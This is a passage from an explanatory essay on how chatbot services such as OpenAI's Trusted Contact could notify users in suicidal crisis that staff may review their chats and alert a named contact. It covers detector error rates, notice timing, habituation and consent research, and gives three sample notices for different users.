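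Users may also be unsure what counts as a cue. In May, OpenAI described it as talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern, but the help page now refers to suicide. A person who hurts themselves without wanting to die cannot tell from these descriptions whether their chat would count.

Automated detection adds its own errors. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users in a given week, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk, a share in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Its detector flags 90% of the people at risk (90% sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (99% specificity).

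| Hypothetical week | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct. The other 9,985 people flagged see a notice they don't need, and the detector misses 150 people at risk, who see no notice.

For those 150, the harm depends on whether the company can pass on their chats without notice. OpenAI promises in its description of Trusted Contact that if a user doesn't receive the notice, it will not send the conversation for human review or notify the contact. Under that rule, the user loses a chance of help but keeps their privacy. If a company passed on chats without such a rule, users could lose their privacy without warning. Because OpenAI's promise appears in the description of one feature, it may not cover every reason its staff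 might read a chat.

### Whether a late notice is still a warning

A Trusted Contact user sees the notice only after typing the words that triggered it, so for those words it fails the timing test for meaningful notice. It does appear before a reviewer reads the chat, before any alert is sent, and before the user types anything else.

At that point, the user can still withhold further details or get in touch with the contact first, using conversation starters that ChatGPT suggests. They can also remove the contact in settings, but neither the announcement nor the help page explains whether this stops an alert that reviewers are already considering. OpenAI also doesn't describe a way to tell the reviewers that the user was quoting a lyric, or that the contact is the wrong person to alert that night.

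The notice comes too late to warn the user about the message that triggered it, so for that message it is only a courtesy. It gives some warning about what follows, since the user can still influence how the contact hears the news, though perhaps not whether they hear it. Most of the warning came earlier, when the user chose the contact. The notice reminds users who remember that choice of something they agreed to, but those who have forgotten it have disclosed suicidal thoughts without knowing who might find out.

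A notice that appears after a disclosure can't discourage that disclosure, which helps detection. A company worried that warnings silence people might therefore give the notice late. But users will learn from their first notice how the system works, and they may be more careful in the next conversation.

An earlier notice would have to respond to a weaker cue, such as a user writing that nothing matters any more. A company could also show the notice just before the chatbot asks about suicide, which needs no detector because the software controls when it asks the question.

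### Why a notice can come sooner than an alert

A company can accept many more false alarms when showing a notice than when sending an alert. A mistaken notice takes a few seconds of the user's time and perhaps irritates them, whereas a mistaken alert frightens a relative, reveals something private and may damage a relationship.

Suppose, for illustration, that a correct notice does 50 units of good and a mistaken one does 1 unit of harm. Showing the notice is then worthwhile on average if more than about 2% of flags are right (1/51). If a correct alert does 100 units of good and a mistaken one does 25 units of harm, sending alerts is worthwhile on average only if more than 20% of flags are right (25/125). In the hypothetical service, 12% of flags are right, which is enough to justify a notice but not an automatic alert, so a person has to check the chat before the service sends an alert.

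The service could also use a more sensitive setting for notices alone. With 97% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would show the notice to 1,455 of the 1,500 people at risk and to 49,925 others. Just under 3% of the notices would go to people at risk, which is still above the 2% threshold. The number of at-risk people who got no notice would fall from 150 to 45.

OpenAI uses the same trigger for the notice and the human review, so it cannot give notice earlier unless its staff also read more chats. A company could separate the two by first explaining in general terms who might read the chat, then telling the user if a review begins. The second message would give the user new information.

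### The chance to respond

After reading a notice, the user needs time and a way to react. *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier research and classifies notices by features such as timing and whether they block the user from continuing. A blocking notice makes the user press a button to proceed. This gives the company a record that the notice appeared, but puts an obstacle in front of someone asking for help. A non-blocking notice leaves the message box open but is easy to ignore.

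For a person in crisis, the better choice is usually a non-blocking notice inside the chatbot's reply, with buttons for asking who would see the chat or objecting to the contact. Reviewers must see the user's answer. If a user writes "that was from a play I'm in" and the reviewer sees only the flagged message, the explanation can't affect the reviewer's decision.

Silence is harder to interpret. The user may have fallen asleep, run out of battery or decided not to answer, and none of these is consent. The company has to decide how long to wait. Ten minutes may be reasonable after an ambiguous remark, but there may be no time to wait if a suicide attempt is in progress.

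### Human review

At OpenAI, a small team of specially trained people reviews the flagged conversation, and the company aims to finish in under an hour. Even that is a long wait for someone in immediate danger. Reviewers work from text, so they can't hear the user's voice, and they may not know the user's slang or family. OpenAI does not mention reviewers asking the user anything before they decide.

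The number of flagged chats limits how carefully reviewers can read each one. At five minutes a chat, the hypothetical service's 11,335 weekly flags would take about 945 hours to review, the work of about 24 full-time reviewers. At the same rates, ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would generate about 9 million flags a week. No small team could review that many, so OpenAI must be flagging far fewer conversations, perhaps because few users have named a contact or because its threshold is much higher. A higher threshold would spare many people an unnecessary review, but it would usually miss more of those at risk.

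Review also reduces privacy even when no alert follows. In the hypothetical service, strangers would read the chats of 9,985 people who were not at risk. A notice that mentions the contact but not the reviewers would leave out the most common disclosure.

### What the contact learns

If the reviewers find a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* quotes its opening as saying that the user "may be going through a difficult time". The contact can then open further details, which say that the user discussed suicide. OpenAI does not share the chat or a transcript.

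Leaving out the transcript protects much of what the user wrote, such as comments about a marriage, a debt or the contact. But the message still reveals that the user talked about suicide, which is the fact many users would most want to control. The contact also learns little about how serious the risk is, because the same message could follow a bleak remark or a detailed plan. OpenAI does warn contacts that its systems may misinterpret a conversation.

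In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, avoid guilt or judgement, and call the emergency services if they fear immediate danger. If they can't reach the user, it suggests trying another trusted person. So a user who agreed that her sister could know may find the police at the door, or learn that her sister has phoned their parents. OpenAI says it tells users that it may notify their contact. A more complete notice would add that the contact then decides what to do.

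The alert can also fail if the contact is asleep, on a flight or no longer on speaking terms with the user. Each account can have only one contact. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone for safety.

### Telling the person afterwards

*Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (Pendse, Stapleton and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who mentioned suicidal thoughts in a private Facebook group for separated and divorced women. Police came to her door at midnight, and she never learned how or why it had happened.

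A Trusted Contact user would at least know that an alert was possible. But OpenAI does not describe any message telling the user what the reviewers decided, so someone who reads that OpenAI "may" notify her sister could be left wondering whether it did.

Once the user is calmer, the company should give them a fuller notice. It would explain who read the conversation, whether they alerted anyone and, if so, what they said and when. It would also let the user change the contact or dispute the decision. US substance-use treatment programmes already follow a similar rule for patients who arrive unable to understand.

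A chatbot can't easily tell when a user is ready for an explanation of confidentiality. A user who asks about pasta the next morning may be feeling better or avoiding the subject. Some people never return, and others share a phone with the person they were writing about. A company could put the explanation in the original chat, where the user can open it when ready, and keep the word "suicide" out of any lock-screen notification.

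### What timing does to attention

Schaub favours notices that appear when they become relevant. Spice (2016), in *Better Design Improves Understanding of Online Privacy Notices*, gives Schaub's example of a phone app that requests access to the user's contact list. Schaub expected a notice at the moment of access to work better than one at installation.

Some of the same researchers used a history quiz app to test when to show a privacy notice. They displayed it in the app store, when the app started, during play or afterwards, and asked people to recall it after a distraction or delay. People were significantly more likely to remember the notice if they had seen it during play than in the store. Redesigning the store notice improved recall, but people still remembered notices shown during play better.

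An onboarding notice resembles the one in the app store, so this result supports repeating the notice during the conversation. However, the players were not in crisis and could pause a quiz without losing much. Remembering a notice also doesn't prove that someone understood it or would have acted on it.

Prominence also matters. *Bolder is better* describes an experiment in which 2,274 people tried a fictitious fitness-tracking app, supposedly to give feedback on its usability, and then had to recall its data practices. Short notices made people more aware of these practices if the notices were prominent, especially when the practices were risky. An alert to a relative is a serious consequence, so a short, prominent notice about it might hold attention well.

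### What repetition does to attention

People respond less to warnings they see often, which psychologists call habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which Anderson and colleagues repeatedly showed people security warnings. Their response weakened at the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Habituation to warnings on one computer system can also carry over to another. Attention recovers after a period without the warnings.

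People dismiss notices out of habituation, but also because they may misunderstand the warning or the system behind it, as *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) points out in discussing how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities handle security and privacy notifications. Different wording might correct a misunderstanding, but more repetition won't.

These findings are a reason not to show a confidentiality notice on a timer. If it looks like the reminders about AI that several US states require, users may learn to dismiss both. It should look different and return only when something has changed, such as when the user first mentions suicide, when a review begins or when the user replaces the contact. A person who comes back after several months could reasonably see it again, since their attention to it has had time to recover.

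Consistency may help people who are confused. *I'm trying not to get hacked* also cites a reminder system that Eskandar and colleagues designed for people with mild cognitive impairment travelling in automated vehicles. Predictable timing, prompts that adapted to the person and cues through more than one sense improved comprehension and reduced anxiety. Travelling in a car is very different from a late-night chat, but it would take little effort to try showing a notice in the same place and at the same kind of moment every time.

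### Consent inside the conversation

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) argue that a single agreement before the first message isn't enough, because users can't foresee what a conversation will reveal. They propose that the chatbot communicate about privacy during the conversation, giving light cues when a message is particularly sensitive or when harmless-looking details add up to something revealing. At the end, it would summarise what someone could infer about the user.

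The researchers had language models play both sides of 240 mental-health conversations, based on profiles from a national health survey. Another model tried to infer 21 personal attributes from each conversation. On its first guess, it recovered about a third of a profile on average. With up to three guesses per attribute, it correctly inferred at least one sensitive mental-health attribute in 239 of the 240 conversations. Users in greater distress were no more exposed than others. However, the simulated users revealed mental-health details much more often than people in real counselling sessions did, so these exposure rates are probably too high.

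Wang and colleagues studied inference rather than alerts, but their work reveals a weakness in many possible notices. "We may contact someone if you mention suicide" implies that users can prevent an alert by avoiding the word. If the software also responds to indirect signs, a user could avoid the word and still trigger an alert. The notice should therefore describe what the company is concerned about rather than list words.

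Wang and colleagues' end-of-conversation summary could form part of the fuller notice, but its timing would need care, because few people would want a list of their probable diagnoses straight after describing a crisis. The researchers leave open whether users would behave differently if they had this information.

Pendse and colleagues go further with what they call a consent-forward approach, under which a service would have to ask for and earn a user's approval before doing anything with their data. Consent would be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and not burdensome to give or refuse. They describe consent as a continuing dialogue, not a single choice at sign-up.

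Trusted Contact does fairly well by these standards. Users opt in, can change their minds, and don't have to name anyone to use ChatGPT. It does less well on specificity, because users can choose the contact but, as far as OpenAI explains, not what would justify an alert. Users also can't reverse the disclosure once the contact has read the message.

Pendse and colleagues propose a digital version of the psychiatric advance directives in the 988 Lifeline's guide to give people more control. Apps would consult these directives before collecting any data. A chatbot company could start by asking users at sign-up whom to alert, whom never to alert, and whether to tell the user first. The answers would then be available if the user was later too drunk or upset to give them.

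Most people would probably skip the questions, so the company would need a default. Pendse and colleagues would have a service collect no data without a directive, which is hard to reconcile with any monitoring for suicide risk. They argue for their approach, partly from their own experience of mental-health care, but do not test it. Their article is most useful for decisions that people can make in advance, and less useful when someone has made none and is now in danger.

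### Rejection, evasion and indifference

A person who has just confided something painful may reasonably take a notice as a sign that they are being turned away, especially if it replaces an answer or looks like a legal warning. The chatbot should respond to what the person wrote before explaining who might see it, and make clear that the conversation can go on. It should not repeat the notice after every dark sentence. Even then, some users will feel hurt. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that repeated requests for consent could put people off seeking support, and suggest that advisory boards of people with experience of mental-health services help find the right balance.

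Notices could also teach users to evade detection. Someone who sees one after mentioning a plan may call the plan fiction next time. A company can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by explaining who may be contacted without revealing how the detector works. Notices exist to let users choose what to disclose, but a user might withhold a detail that would have saved their life.

Secrecy about when a service will break confidentiality also makes people less honest with it. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had used suicide hotlines found it hard to understand when the lines would send responders without consent. The people surveyed named this lack of transparency as a core reason for not being honest about how suicidal they felt.

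Many users will ignore the notice, which is a good reason to improve it. It is still worth showing because those users can scroll back to it later. The company causes harm if it treats a displayed notice as proof of consent, or uses it to excuse something a reasonable user would not have expected.

### Three sample notices

These samples are for a hypothetical US service. Its trained staff review flagged chats and can message one named person, who learns that suicide came up but doesn't see the chat. For a user under 18, that person is a linked parent, and the service calls 911 only if the danger is immediate and it can't reach the parent. The service gives each notice at the first hint of suicidal thoughts, after replying to what the user wrote and before staff read anything. Nobody has tested the wording, and a company with different rules would have to change it.

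**For a distressed adult:**

> You can keep talking here. If we think your life may be in danger, our trained staff may read this chat and then message Maya, your trusted contact. We'd tell her that suicide came up, but we wouldn't show her what you wrote. She might call you or ask the emergency services to help. If Maya is the wrong person tonight, you can tell us here. You can call or text 988 to talk to someone now.

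The opening sentence addresses the user's fear of rejection before anything alarming appears. "Our trained staff" come before Maya because they would see the chat first, and "may" is accurate because they haven't decided anything yet. The notice names Maya because a person could read "a contact" without realising who it was. It uses "suicide" because the alert would, and a softer phrase would hide what Maya would learn. OpenAI's guidance for contacts notes that, according to research, asking people whether they are suicidal does not increase suicidal thoughts, so there is little reason to avoid the word.

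The sentence about emergency services covers what Maya might do on her own. The offer to object gives the user a usable choice if a reviewer reads the answer. Replacing Maya may take too long if a new contact has to accept an invitation, so the service should let users name a second person in advance. The crisis line comes last because it is meant to add to the conversation, not end it.

**For an adult who says they have been drinking:**

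> You can keep talking here. If we think your life may be in danger, our staff may read this chat. They may then message your brother Sam. They'd tell him that suicide came up, but they wouldn't show him what you wrote. He might call for emergency help. This note will stay in the chat, and we'll show it again next time you open it. If you need help now, you can call or text 988.

Most sentences here contain a single fact, so a reader who gets lost can start again at the next sentence. Shorter rights warnings did not improve comprehension in the mock-crime experiment, so the simpler sentences may help less than hoped. The wording is "your brother Sam" rather than just "Sam" because a drunk reader might take a moment to work out who Sam is.

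The notice doesn't mention drinking. The user has already brought it up, and "because you've been drinking" would suggest that the company had judged them unable to decide. The notice also doesn't include a question about how much they have drunk, because the answer would be a poor guide to what they understand. It includes a promise to show the note again because the user may not remember the notice or the conversation in the morning.

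**For a 15-year-old with a linked parent account:**

> You're not in trouble, and you can keep talking here. If we think you might try to end your life, a trained person who works for us may read this chat. They may then text your mom, because her account is linked to yours. She won't see what you wrote, but she'll know it was about suicide. We'll try to tell you before we text her. If we can't reach her and you're in danger right now, we may call 911. Would it be safe for your mom to know? You can also call or text 988.

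A teenager may expect punishment, so the notice deals with that first. The phrase "a trained person who works for us" makes clear that the reviewer works for the company, which "trained reviewers" would not. The notice also explains why the service would contact her mother, so that she doesn't think the company found the number by spying on her. If there were no linked account, the service would have to remove the sentences about her mother and state what it would do instead.

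The wording "We'll try to tell you" follows Childline's practice of talking to the child first, and allows for the rare case where a warning would be dangerous. The question about safety matters most for a teenager whose parent is the problem. If she answers "no", a reviewer has to see her answer before anyone texts the parent, and the chatbot should help her think of another adult. A company should not ask the question if it would text the parent whatever she answered.

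### Checking that the person has understood

An "I understand" button would not identify people like the drinkers in the alcohol experiment, who could recognise what a warning meant but struggled to explain it. The chatbot should therefore ask an open question after the notice: "We want to be sure we explained that clearly. Who might we contact, and what would they find out?" This wording makes the company responsible for any misunderstanding.

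A distressed adult who answers "Maya, and she'd know I was suicidal" has understood the main point. If he answers "nobody, it's private", the chatbot should correct him in one sentence, based on his account settings, and continue the conversation.

For someone who has been drinking, the question could be shortened to "Who might we message?" Answering correctly that night doesn't guarantee that they will remember the next day, so the service should ask again when they return. It should also ask a 15-year-old whether the company would wait for her permission before texting her mother. The correct answer is no, but she may well think it is yes.

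Nobody should have to pass this check to keep talking. If a user ignores the question, the service should keep the notice visible and not record the silence as agreement. If someone may already have attempted suicide, the chatbot should skip the question and focus on getting them help.
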